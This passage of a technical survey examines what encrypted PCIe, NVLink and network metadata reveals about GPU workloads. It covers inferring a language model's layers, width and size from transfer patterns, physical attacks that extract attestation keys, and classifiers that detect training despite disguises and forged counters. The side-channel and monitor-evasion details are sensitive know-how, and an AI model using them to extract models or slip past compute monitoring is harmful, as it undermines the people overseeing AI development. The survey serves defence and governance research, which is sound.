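| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 7 ms |

Fixed overhead accounts for most of a small copy's duration, so an observer who knew only the duration could hardly tell 4 KB from 64 KB. For larger copies, duration is a good indicator of size. Someone recording the link itself could count the bytes. In one test, 8.25 GiB of copies from the GPU led to 8.44 GiB of decryption on the host, so a count of the encrypted data would have overstated the amount copied by only about 2%.

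Confidential mode may even make it easier to notice when a model is being loaded. The server copied data to the GPU at 51.6 GB/s without confidential mode, while Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s with it in one part of their paper and 3.5 GB/s in another. At either speed, loading the weights takes at least five times as long, which gives an observer with slow instruments more time to measure it.

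Kernel launches also slowed, from 3.45 microseconds to 15.7, and in an eight-GPU set-up the added delay rose from about 12 microseconds to 31. If each launch produces its own burst of PCIe traffic, the gaps between bursts would be long enough for a protocol analyser to separate them.

The number of kernel launches could give a clue to the architecture. Asad and Grunseid built a synthetic language model with 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each, plus one more multiplication at the end. Each step of text generation needed about 181 launches. From that count alone, an observer could not distinguish 36 layers of five kernels from 45 layers of four or 30 layers of six. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole step as one CUDA graph, the host launched it only once, which removed the clue.

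Real serving software can fall between these extremes. The tested version of vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer and made an estimated 185 or so launches per step for Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. This estimate comes from dividing the added delay by the delay per launch, not from counting bursts on the link, and it matches the expected number of pieces.

It is also unclear how much of each kernel launch an observer could see. Asad and Grunseid believe that launches pass through the encrypted command channel to the GSP, and they cite Gu and colleagues for the structure of that channel. But Gu and colleagues say that only the kernel-mode driver communicates with the GSP, while the closed-source CUDA software handles most of a kernel launch itself. The GSP channel has plaintext sequence numbers, so if launches use it, an operator might be able to count them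 directly in host memory. Otherwise, the operator would have to recognise launches from the pattern of encrypted traffic.

Confidential mode also affects the timing of text generation. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the host while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, standard software had to wait for the copy to finish, which left the GPU idle between steps. For Qwen3-8B at the highest load, the average time per token rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds. These pauses could make each step easier to identify in PCIe traffic. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of the slowdown by moving the copy to a separate software thread, so the pauses depend on the operator's software as much as on the GPU.

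NVIDIA does disable kernel profiling in confidential mode so that it can't leak protected data. Hu and colleagues used this kind of profiler in place of bus probes, so nobody could repeat their experiment in the same way on a GPU in that mode.

### Whether PCIe encryption hides packet headers

NVIDIA's staging-buffer scheme encrypts data before it reaches the PCIe link. The PCIe standard also has its own encryption, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which works on the packets themselves. *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)* (Makaram and Harriman, 2021) explains that IDE encrypts the data in a packet but not the header. IDE protects the header only against changes, so an observer can still read all of it.

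PCIe 6.0 added an option to encrypt part of the header to prevent side-channel attacks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Partial Header Encryption In Integrity And Data Encryption For PCIe* lists four settings, each hiding more of the address than the last. The table shows how precisely an observer could still locate an access.

| Highest address bit hidden | Smallest region an observer can identify |
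| --- | --- |
| 17 | 256 KiB |
| 25 | 64 MiB |
| 33 | 16 GiB |
| 41 | 4 TiB |

At the strongest setting, the address reveals almost nothing on most servers, but at the weakest an observer could still follow repeated accesses to the same 256 KiB area. The option also hides the fields that mark which bytes of the first and last four-byte words are in use, but leaves the information needed for routing and basic processing unencrypted. It doesn't encrypt the length field either, so an observer can still measure each packet to within a few bytes.

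Current NVIDIA systems may not use PCIe link encryption (IDE) yet. According to driver release notes cited by Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell both support encrypted transfers only through staging buffers. Linux gained initial support for IDE in February 2026.

The move to link encryption could expose more address information. It is meant to let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly, without a staging buffer. Packet headers would then contain the addresses of the program's own buffers, and an observer might see which ones the GPU reads repeatedly. To prevent this, operators would also need to turn on partial header encryption.

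Separately, The Hacker News (2025) reported three flaws in IDE that Intel employees had found. One could let an attacker reorder packets without the receiver noticing, which would help them interfere with traffic but would be of little use to someone who only listens.

### What repeated ciphertext reveals in host memory

Unlike NVIDIA's PCIe encryption, the memory encryption in current server CPUs is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone observing the host's memory bus can't read the data but can see when the value at an address stays the same or returns to an earlier one.

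In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this to steal secret keys. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket, and recorded the traffic of modern DDR5 server memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up. It could record only one memory channel, while the Intel servers needed at least 16, so the researchers modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel.

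Chuang and colleagues attacked a program that signs messages with a secret key. The program processes the key a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select an entry from a table. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the program filled the table, then watched which ciphertext reappeared when the program used the table. Each match gave them a few more bits of the key.

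With an Intel key obtained this way, the researchers could forge attestations, the signed reports meant to prove that a machine is running in protected mode. They also reused an NVIDIA attestation from another computer and ran GPU workloads without protection while appearing to pass the check. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on an attestation from a machine that someone else holds. Intel and AMD say their systems are not designed to stop such physical attacks.

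The attack came a few weeks after two related ones (The Hacker News, October 2025). One of them, WireTap, used an interposer for the older DDR4 memory to extract an Intel attestation key.

Repeated ciphertext can reveal a neural network too. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights this way, but it exploited a CPU's memory encryption. The attack doesn't work on the GPU's PCIe traffic, because the advancing counters prevent the ciphertext from repeating, and a device that fits into a memory socket can't reach a GPU's HBM.

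### No known recovery through an encrypted GPU link

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recovered a model, or its text or image inputs, from recordings of an encrypted GPU link. The emulated Hermes attack by Jain and colleagues needed readable addresses to match transfers to layers. The host-memory attack by Song and colleagues relied on contention between neighbouring GPUs, not a recording of a link.

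*PAGE404* (2026) describes another attack by a neighbour, based on delays when a GPU moves pages of memory. In a test with 20 prompts to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, the attacker could tell when the model was processing a prompt and when it was generating text. Both phases take longer with more tokens, so the attacker could estimate the lengths of the prompt and the answer, but could not recover their content.

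No attack has been published, perhaps partly because few people have tried. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that nobody has systematically studied the side channels specific to transformers in these protected environments. It singles out attention patterns and access to stored attention results.

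## Calculating what link traffic would reveal about a large language model

Researchers tested most of these attacks on small image classifiers, and nobody has published a similar attack on a large language model. But the amount of data a language model moves depends mainly on its dimensions, so we can estimate what an observer would see.

The example here is Llama 3 70B, whose dimensions Meta has published. It has 80 layers and represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, which is the model's width. The calculations assume two-byte (16-bit) numbers and an observer who has only link metadata. They are illustrative, but several can be checked against published measurements of similar models.

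### Loading the model

Llama 3 70B has about 70.6 billion parameters, so loading it at two bytes per parameter moves about 141 GB from the host. If eight GPUs share the model, each receives roughly 17.6 GB. An observer can learn the product of the parameter count and the bytes per parameter from the total, but not either factor separately. A model with 141 billion one-byte parameters would move the same amount, as would a deeper, narrower model with the same parameter count and precision.

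The observer could learn much more if the software copies each tensor separately. A tensor is a block of numbers, such as one weight matrix. *InstantInfer* (2026) describes copying them one by one as the traditional way to load a language model. Each layer of Llama 3 70B includes a list of 8,192 scaling factors and a square matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 weights. If w is the width and b is the number of bytes per number, their sizes are:

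scaling factors: w × b = 16,384

square matrix: w² × b = 134,217,728

Dividing the second equation by the first gives w = 8,192, so b = 2. The same set of sizes would repeat 80 times, which gives the depth.

This calculation goes wrong if the two tensors have different precisions. Operators often compress the large matrices to one byte per number and leave the scaling factors at two. The square matrix would then take up 67,108,864 bytes, and the observer would wrongly infer a width of 4,096 with four-byte numbers.

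The observer also has to see where each tensor ends. In confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid found that copies from the GPU crossed PCIe in pieces of about 517 KB, and copies to the GPU probably work the same way. If so, the observer would have to rely on pauses between tensors. These may be easy to find, since *FlashBoot* (2026) reports that existing loaders left the link idle more than 97% of the time because of the work they did for each tensor. *FlashBoot* proposes storing the weights contiguously and moving them in one large transfer. An operator who did this to load models faster would also hide the tensor sizes.

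### The host link after loading

After loading, the host link carries little more than prompts, new tokens and launch commands, and CUDA graphs can hide the individual layers. An observer can still time each step of text generation. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so it has to read them from memory at least once per step. Eight H100s can read about 24 TB/s in total, so reading 141 GB of weights takes at least 5.9 milliseconds. If the observer saw a step every 10 milliseconds, the GPUs could have read at most 240 GB per step. That would rule out a dense model with more than 240 GB of weights, but not a smaller one.

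### Key-value cache sent to the host

The attention results that a language model stores for each token are called keys and values. If this key-value cache outgrows the GPU's memory, the software can move part of it to the host. Kanichai, De Matteis and Trivedi (2026), in *Building py-kvcache*, give its size as:

bytes per token = layers × 2 × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128. The heads are parallel parts of an attention layer, and each stores one key and one value per token. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 80 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

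*Towards Multi-Model LLM Schedulers* (2026) reports measurements of 0.035 MB per token for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.14 MB for Qwen3-8B, which match the formula. Both models have 36 layers, and the fourfold difference arises because Qwen2.5-3B has 2 key-value heads while Qwen3-8B has 8. Cache size alone is therefore a poor guide to depth. Llama 3 70B's 327,680 bytes per token would also fit a model with 40 layers and 16 key-value heads, or one with 160 layers and 4.

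To get the bytes per token, the observer also needs the number of tokens. It helps that software moves the cache in blocks. *Strata* (Xie, An and colleagues, 2025) lists typical block sizes of 16 tokens in vLLM, 32 in TensorRT-LLM and 1 in SGLang (the last two are also serving programs). With 16-token blocks, cache transfers for Llama 3 70B would always total a multiple of 5 MiB.

Some software might expose the number of layers directly. *LMCache* (2025) describes vLLM's basic offloading feature as sending 16 tokens at a time, one layer at a time. For Llama 3 70B, that would mean 80 pieces of 64 KiB for every 16-token block. But this depends on the software. When Kanichai and colleagues traced a 40,960-token prompt on Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, a later version of vLLM's offloading used 21 transfers and LMCache used 640 for the same data, so neither count reflected the number of layers.

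### Counting the sums between accelerators

At 141 GB, the model doesn't fit in the memory of one 80 GB H100. A common solution is tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices in every layer across several GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial result, and the GPUs then add these together in an operation called an all-reduce. Each layer needs two all-reduces, one after attention and one after the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each forward pass needs 160 all-reduces.

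*Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) counts these operations for three smaller Llama models running in vLLM. The last row of the table applies the same pattern to Llama 3 70B.

| Model | Layers | All-reduces per forward pass | Message size for one token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 57 | 6,144 bytes |
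| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 65 | 8,192 bytes |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 81 | 10,240 bytes |
| Llama 3 70B (calculated) | 80 | 161 | 16,384 bytes |

The number of all-reduces is always twice the number of layers, plus one for the embedding, the step that turns tokens into lists of numbers. For the 8B model, switching from two GPUs to four changed neither the number of all-reduces nor the message size.

An observer who counted 161 all-reduces could therefore infer 80 layers, if they could tell the operations apart. At 10 milliseconds per step, the all-reduces would be about 62 microseconds apart on average. A counter read once per second would give only the total traffic, which depends jointly on the number of tokens and the model's depth and width. Xu and colleagues used a software profiler, so their results confirm the number of operations but not whether an observer could separate them on an encrypted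 NVLink connection.

The count can also give the wrong number of layers. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) leaves the number of collective operations per layer as a variable in its latency model. A model that computed its attention and feed-forward parts in parallel could add both results in one all-reduce, so 160 all-reduces might mean 160 layers.

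Serving software can create the opposite problem. *TokenWeave* (Gond, Kwatra and Ramjee, 2025) splits large batches in two, so that the GPUs can work on one half while they exchange results for the other. Its tests used Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same dimensions as Llama 3 70B. Splitting would roughly double the count to 320, and an observer might conclude that the model had 160 layers. However, TokenWeave leaves small batches whole, so the observer could notice the count drop when the server was quiet.

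### Separating the width from the batch size

During text generation, each all-reduce message contains one list of numbers for every sequence in the batch, so the message size is batch size × width × bytes per number. Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference*, calculate a message of 128 KB for the 70B model with a batch of 8. A model twice as wide, at 16,384, would send a message of the same size with a batch of 4.

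The observer can narrow down the model's width by waiting for the batch size to change. Suppose three messages contain 114,688, 131,072 and 180,224 bytes. A width of 8,192 would give batches of 7, 8 and 11 sequences. A width of 16,384 is impossible because the first batch would contain 3.5 sequences. A width of 4,096 would also fit, with batches of 14, 16 and 22, but only if every batch size happened to be even. If odd and even sizes are equally likely, the chance that ten independent batches all have even sizes is 1 in 1,024.

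This works less well if the software pads batches to a few fixed sizes, which is common with CUDA graphs. If every batch were a multiple of 8, the observer would see only multiples of 131,072 bytes. They might have to wait until the server handles a single request without padding.

An observer who is also a customer could send prompts of known lengths. Jiang, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* that when a model reads a prompt, message size also scales with the prompt's length. Each additional token would add 16,384 bytes to the message if the software processed the whole prompt in one pass.

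An observer could also cancel out the batch size by comparing the all-reduce message with the message each GPU sends after the last layer. At that point, each GPU holds scores for part of the vocabulary, and the GPUs gather these in one place. Xu and colleagues measured 64,128 scores per GPU with two GPUs and 32,064 with four, which makes a vocabulary of 128,256 in both cases. Llama 3 70B has the same vocabulary, so with eight GPUs each would send 16,032 scores per sequence. Its all-reduce message has 8,192 numbers per sequence. If both messages use the same precision, the score message is 1.957 times as large as the all-reduce message, whatever the batch size. An observer who knew the vocabulary size and the number of GPUs could use this ratio to calculate the model's width.

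### From message size to bytes on the link

The observer sees the number of bytes crossing a link, which can differ considerably from the size of the original message. The table gives the number of bytes each GPU would send for one 131,072-byte all-reduce among eight GPUs.

| Method | Bytes sent by each GPU |
| --- | --- |
| Ring | 229,376 |
| Ring, with an 8-byte flag for every 120 bytes of data | About 244,700 |
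| Ring, with a 4-byte flag for every 4 bytes of data | 458,752 |
| Chain | 131,072 at the ends, 262,144 elsewhere |
| Adding inside the switch | 147,456 |

In a ring, each GPU passes pieces of the data to the next. According to *KernelSight-LM* (2026), each of P GPUs sends 2(P − 1)/P times the message size, or 1.75 times for eight GPUs. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations, usually adds flags to small messages but not to large ones. These flags signal to the receiving GPU that the data is ready. A flag for every four bytes of data doubles the traffic, so an observer who didn't know about the flags could mistake a width of 8,192 for 16,384.

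The chain would be the easiest to recognise. *Snoopie* (2026), a tool for displaying traffic between GPUs, showed less traffic at the first and last of eight GPUs with a chain, and almost equal traffic at all eight with a ring.

NVIDIA's newer switches can do the addition themselves. With this method, each of the N GPUs sends 1 + 1/N times the message size, according to Jiang, Su and colleagues. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA disables the switch's multicast feature in confidential mode, so the method may not be available there. That would leave the observer with fewer possibilities to consider.

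Compression could make the width harder to recover. Current NVIDIA switches can't correctly add compressed numbers that have different scale factors, so serving software keeps these messages at 16 bits. Jiang, Su and colleagues designed a switch that can, and in their prototype and simulations it nearly halved the traffic with a negligible loss of accuracy. An observer who assumed 16-bit numbers would then mistake a width of 8,192 for one slightly above 4,096.

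### Dividing the model by layer

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers, called a stage. The GPUs exchange data only at the boundaries between stages, so the number of messages reflects the number of stages rather than the number of layers. Xu and colleagues counted two messages per boundary in each forward pass. At that rate, Llama 3 70B split into eight stages would generate 14 messages per pass, compared with 161 all-reduces under tensor parallelism.

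The message size still gives the product of batch and width. Xu and colleagues describe the two messages as keys and values, but this doesn't fit their measurements. Each message contained 4,096 numbers per token, the full width of the 8B model, whereas the model's keys for one layer take up only 1,024. The messages are more likely to contain activations.

Large systems often use tensor parallelism inside each machine and pipeline parallelism between machines. If Llama 3 70B ran in two stages, an observer watching one stage would count 80 or 81 all-reduces and might infer 40 layers. An observer at the network switches would see even less. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that tensor-parallel traffic that stays inside a machine doesn't pass through those switches.

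### Mixture-of-experts models

Many leading language models now use a mixture-of-experts design with hundreds of experts, according to *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026). The experts are smaller networks that replace the single feed-forward part of a layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In the setup that *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes, each GPU holds some of the experts, receives the tokens that need them, and sends the results back. The amount of data sent in each direction varies with the router's choices.

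The total number of experts has very little effect on this traffic. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives an example in which each token goes to one expert, the load is even, and eight accelerators share the experts. An accelerator with 50 MB of activations to distribute keeps an eighth and sends the remaining 43.75 MB to the others, whether the model has 8 experts or 800.

When each token uses several experts, existing systems usually send one copy to each GPU that holds any of them. *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) explains that traffic therefore depends mainly on how many GPUs a token visits, not how many experts it uses. If N GPUs share E experts evenly and the router picks k at random, the chance that a particular GPU holds none of them is:

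C(E − E/N, k) / C(E, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *INC-MoE* (2026) applies the formula to 64 experts, 8 choices per token and 4 GPUs, and finds that a token has to go to an average of 2.74 of the 3 other GPUs. With 256 experts, the same formula gives 2.71. Uneven routing could easily hide this difference of about 1%. Reducing the choices from 8 to 4 with 64 experts has a much larger effect, lowering the average to 2.08. An observer therefore has a better chance of estimating how many experts each token uses than how many experts exist.

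The operator can remove even this clue by using an all-gather, which sends every token to every GPU. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes this as one of three interchangeable ways of distributing tokens. In the *INC-MoE* example, it adds only about 9% to the traffic, and the message sizes no longer depend on the routing.

An observer may have a better chance of counting the experts while the model is loading. *FlashBoot* describes the weights of individual experts as separate tensors of roughly 1 to 50 MB. If the software copied them one by one, the observer might see a long run of equal-sized transfers for every layer.

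### Training traffic and what remains hidden

Large training runs usually use several copies of a model, which combine their gradients (corrections to the weights) after each step. For Llama 3 70B, the gradients total 141 GB at two bytes each, regardless of batch size. An observer who missed the loading of the weights could therefore estimate their size from this exchange, after allowing for how the copies add their gradients together. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) make the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* and get 1.342 TB per step.

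Some training methods let copies of a model train separately for hundreds of steps before they synchronise. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that this reduced the traffic between machines about a hundredfold. Each exchange still covers the whole model, so unless the operator also compresses the data, an observer could get the same estimate after a longer wait.

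None of these calculations depends on the values of the weights. The training data affects the sizes of messages mainly through the number of tokens. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because their routing depends on the text, but the routing would give an observer only a faint clue to the content.

| Property | What metadata gives | Conditions and limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter bytes | Recoverable | The recording includes loading or a full exchange of gradients |
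| Depth | Recoverable | The observer can count individual all-reduces and knows how the operator divided the model; otherwise constrained |
| Width | Constrained | Message size gives batch × width × precision; varying batches can remove the first unknown |
| Expert count | Constrained | Only weakly by traffic between GPUs; more closely if the software loads each expert separately |
| Weight values | Invisible | Transfer sizes don't depend on them |
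| Training data | Invisible | An observer may estimate the number of tokens, but can't read the text |

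## Measured attempts to identify workloads from metadata

A regulator more often wants to know whether a chip is training at all, and may not need the model's depth or width. Several research groups have tested whether coarse signals can detect training. Four of the seven experiments used no link signal, and one combined link traffic with other measurements, which makes it hard to tell how much the link traffic contributed.

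### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari read their nine counters once a second through NVML, NVIDIA's management library. Two measure PCIe traffic, one in each direction, and none measures NVLink traffic. The other seven measure the GPU's power draw, its temperature, memory in use, two clock speeds, and how busy the processor and the memory are.

They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads by their count, although their breakdown by category adds up to only 149. They used nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop card to the B200. In 867 runs the GPU trained a model, in 352 it ran inference, and in 185 it did something else, such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency.

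Software cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, labelled each window as training or not. It labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly, identifying 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others.

A false-alarm rate of 3.1% is high for continuous monitoring. A GPU that never trained would produce about 88 false alarms a day if the monitor checked it every 30 seconds. The errors would probably cluster on a few unusual workloads. A regulator could wait for several alarms in a row or set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more training.

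The 98.2% figure comes from tests on runs that weren't in the training data, but the training data could include other runs of the same workloads, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles unfamiliar models. When Rahman and Tajdari held out whole workloads, excluding disguised ones, accuracy averaged 97.6%. That figure is more useful to a monitor, who can't expect to have seen every model in advance. The classifier also did well on unfamiliar hardware, with over 99% accuracy on each GPU model when trained only on the other eight.

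The amount of arithmetic a workload does per byte moved to or from memory is not enough to identify it as training. Rahman and Tajdari checked 286 configurations that weren't training, and 101 of them fell within the training range for this ratio. Their classifier therefore also uses the way the counters change over time.

### What the PCIe counters contribute

Nobody has published how much the two PCIe counters contribute. The paper refers readers to a chart of feature importance, but the chart there shows detection rates for different disguises.

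Each counter supplies 13 basic statistics, such as the mean and the spread, and one more statistic combines the two PCIe rates. PCIe therefore accounts for 27 of the 166 statistics, or about 16%. The statistics that measure repetition over time use only processor utilisation, power and memory, so this classifier could not directly detect any regular pulse of PCIe traffic that training steps might produce.

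Rahman and Tajdari rely most on power. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on them. This constrains anyone who wants to hide training, but it doesn't identify training by itself, because the monitor doesn't know how many tokens the GPU processed. Inference on three times as many tokens would use about the same energy.

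They also write that the classifier learned to recognise the NVLink traffic of training jobs that span several GPUs. The classifier had no NVLink reading, so it could have done this only indirectly, through the traffic's effects on power, utilisation or other counters. They list NVLink throughput among the signals that a future monitor could add.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Their inputs included network bandwidth, power consumption, memory bandwidth and accelerator core utilisation, so the result does not show how accurate they would be with network bandwidth alone.

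### Disguised training and forged counters

Rahman and Tajdari tried to make training look like something else in 421 of the training runs. In each of five rounds, they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier detected every kind of disguise in its training data.

The more realistic test uses disguises that the classifier has never seen. Its average accuracy on these was 95.2%, or 92.2% when the researchers included disguises by an evader who could inspect the classifier. Those were the hardest to detect, with detection rates of 43% to 87%. (The 98.2% that Gargiulo and Kulp quote as the average for unseen disguises is the overall accuracy.) Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it.

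Training a large model takes long enough that a monitor could watch for weeks, but the extra time may not make up for a detection rate of 43%. The windows aren't independent chances of detection, because a disguise that fools the classifier once may well keep fooling it. If they were independent, the monitor would catch the evader within minutes. The experiments were also small, with at most eight GPUs in one machine, and none of the evaders wrote their own GPU kernels.

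All these results assume that the operator can't forge the counters. This is reasonable when a cloud provider monitors a customer, because the provider controls the host software, but not when a regulator monitors the owner of a data centre. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari say the hardware would have to protect the counters from tampering, sign the readings, and verify the monitoring software. The experiment didn't include such a system.

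Rahman has since proposed a follow-up project, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, on the funding site Manifund. Rahman acknowledges that weaknesses in NVIDIA's software and in the operating system could let an evader insert false readings, and plans to add sensors outside the GPU, including microphones, a thermal camera and magnetic sensors.

Power is easier to check from outside the computer than PCIe traffic, because checking the PCIe counters would require a tap on the link itself. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's own power counter. For undisguised workloads, each extra watt on the counter corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. A regulator could use a meter like this to catch crude forgeries of the power reading.

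### Testing a GPU without trusting its counters

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, considered an operator who may have altered both the host and the GPU. Their monitor sends the GPU a puzzle and measures how long a correct answer takes, rather than reading counters. The method relies on a GPU being slower to answer when it is busy with other work.

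Three of the four puzzles test the processor. One is a random search for a number with a particular property, one is a long calculation whose steps must run in order, and one consists of matrix multiplications. The table gives the average time to solve each puzzle while the same GPU ran a language model. The T4 is an older, smaller NVIDIA GPU.

| Language model on the GPU | Random search (T4) | Ordered calculation (T4) | Matrix puzzle (H100) |
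| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.0 s | 5.1 s | 2.3 s |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 33.3 s | 6.9 s | 3.0 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 s | 9.3 s | 3.8 s |
| Llama 2 | not given | 6.0 s | not given |
| Qwen2.5-72B | not given | not given | 4.7 s |

Every model slowed the GPU down, but the length of the delay does not reliably indicate the model's size. Llama 2 occupied 12 GB of memory and Qwen2.5-7B only 9 GB, yet Llama 2 delayed the ordered calculation much less. Monfared and colleagues think the delay depends on which parts of the GPU each model uses.

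The random search also needs many repetitions, because its solution times follow an exponential distribution. With the averages in the table, an idle GPU would take longer than 51.6 seconds about 7% of the time, and a GPU running Qwen2.5-7B would finish within 19 seconds about 31% of the time. The ordered calculation's times vary far less, averaging 5.216 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds in one set of 100 runs.

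The fourth puzzle tests memory. The monitor fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, requests a result that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data to host memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over PCIe, which adds more than 350 milliseconds. The test uses only the slowness of PCIe, and the monitor never observes the traffic on it.

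Monfared and colleagues measured whether a GPU is busy and whether something else occupies its memory. They did not distinguish training from inference, recognise a model or reconstruct one, and they built no classifier and reported no error rates. Every competing workload they used was inference, although Rahman and Tajdari describe the work as a study of detecting training.

Their method would suit a chip that its owner has declared idle. It is less practical for a chip in legitimate use, because the memory test uses 60 of the 96 GB available and the other puzzles compete with the customer's work. The monitor also can't distinguish an answer from the right chip from one produced by another chip of the same model, a limitation the researchers accept.

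### Limiting the traffic between machines

The clearest evidence from link metadata alone comes from traffic between machines. Copies of a model in training normally combine their gradients after every step, while copies that serve different users don't need to communicate. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give this as the main reason why network traffic could distinguish training from serving, and warn that advances in distributed training may remove this difference.

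Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether metadata can identify workloads, in a project supervised by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. They connected two machines, each with two A100 GPUs, over 100-gigabit Ethernet. Their software counted the bytes and packets sent between the machines, as well as the PCIe traffic inside each one. The software didn't need the contents of the traffic, so the method should also work when the traffic is encrypted.

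| Workload | Traffic between machines |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training of two language models | About 1–3 GB/s |
| Training with rare synchronisation | Close to none, with peaks of 0.15–0.2 GB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |

Ordinary training sent roughly 100,000 times as much data as text generation. That gap is large enough that a monitor doesn't need a classifier, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed an alarm that goes off when traffic exceeds 1 MB/s. The alarm also caught the training run that synchronised rarely, because its traffic rose far above the limit during each exchange.

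The limit could serve as an alarm or a hard cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a cap of 1 MB/s would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but they don't report the speed of a run under the cap. Their traffic totals allow an estimate. The ordinary run exchanged over 10 TB, which would take about 116 days at 1 MB/s, and the run with rare synchronisation exchanged about 100 GB, which would take about 28 hours. For a model of this size, this cap would rule out ordinary training but might only slow down training with rare synchronisation.

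The cap would also slow some legitimate work. Copying a 141 GB model to a machine at 1 MB/s would take 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional large transfers, which a monitor could distinguish from training because the weights travel in only one direction.

A more serious problem is that all the inference workloads tested were small enough to need little communication between machines. Llama 2 70B, for example, ran on a single machine. If an operator split Llama 3 70B across the monitored link by tensor parallelism, the all-reduce messages would total about 2.6 MB per token, so the cap would allow less than one token per second. The monitored boundary would have to enclose a group of machines large enough to hold the whole model.

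The limit would have to grow with the size of that group. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1.4 MB/s just for its prompts and answers, which exceeds the proposed limit. They estimate that training the same model would need around 100 GB/s, so a limit ten or even a hundred times higher would still be far below what training needs.

It's less clear how the limit would affect reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Reinforcement learning is mostly inference, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test it. The limit also wouldn't affect training done inside the group.

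The researchers tested whether they could distinguish training from inference using only signals from links. They chose the thresholds after looking at the same runs and held back no unseen models to check them. The large gap between training and inference makes this less worrying than it would be for a classifier, at least for workloads like the ones they ran. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and the researchers call this version "trivially spoofable."

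### Network records from a production platform

LLMPrism, Jiang and colleagues' diagnostic tool, has used link metadata on a far larger scale. It works from the start time, duration, size and endpoints of each data flow, which network switches already record. The operators of a commercial platform have used it since October 2024 to find out why customers' training jobs run slowly, without being able to see how the customers have set up those jobs.

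LLMPrism first groups GPUs that exchange data, then merges groups that use the same set of machines. Each final group is one training job. It then separates training steps by the long pauses between flows. Within a step, GPUs that pass activations along a pipeline send flows of a single size, while GPUs that combine gradients send flows of several sizes. The tool uses this difference to work out how the customer has divided the work.

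Jiang and colleagues report that one minute of records was enough to separate the jobs and identify how each was divided with 100% accuracy. Their reconstructed step timing was within 0.3% of the true timing.

This is strong evidence that link metadata can reveal how a large training run is organised, even for runs that the tool's designers had never seen. LLMPrism doesn't identify the network's layers, so it doesn't reconstruct the architecture. It also assumes that every job on the platform is training. The regular exchange at the end of each step could probably help distinguish training from inference, but Jiang and colleagues had no inference jobs for comparison.

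### What supply current achieves without a link

Two studies of the current that a GPU draws provide a benchmark. In one, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Using only the current, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data.

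The probe took about 10 million samples per second, but accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples per second. Most of the useful signal lay below 20 kHz. A counter that updates once a second is still far too slow to capture it.

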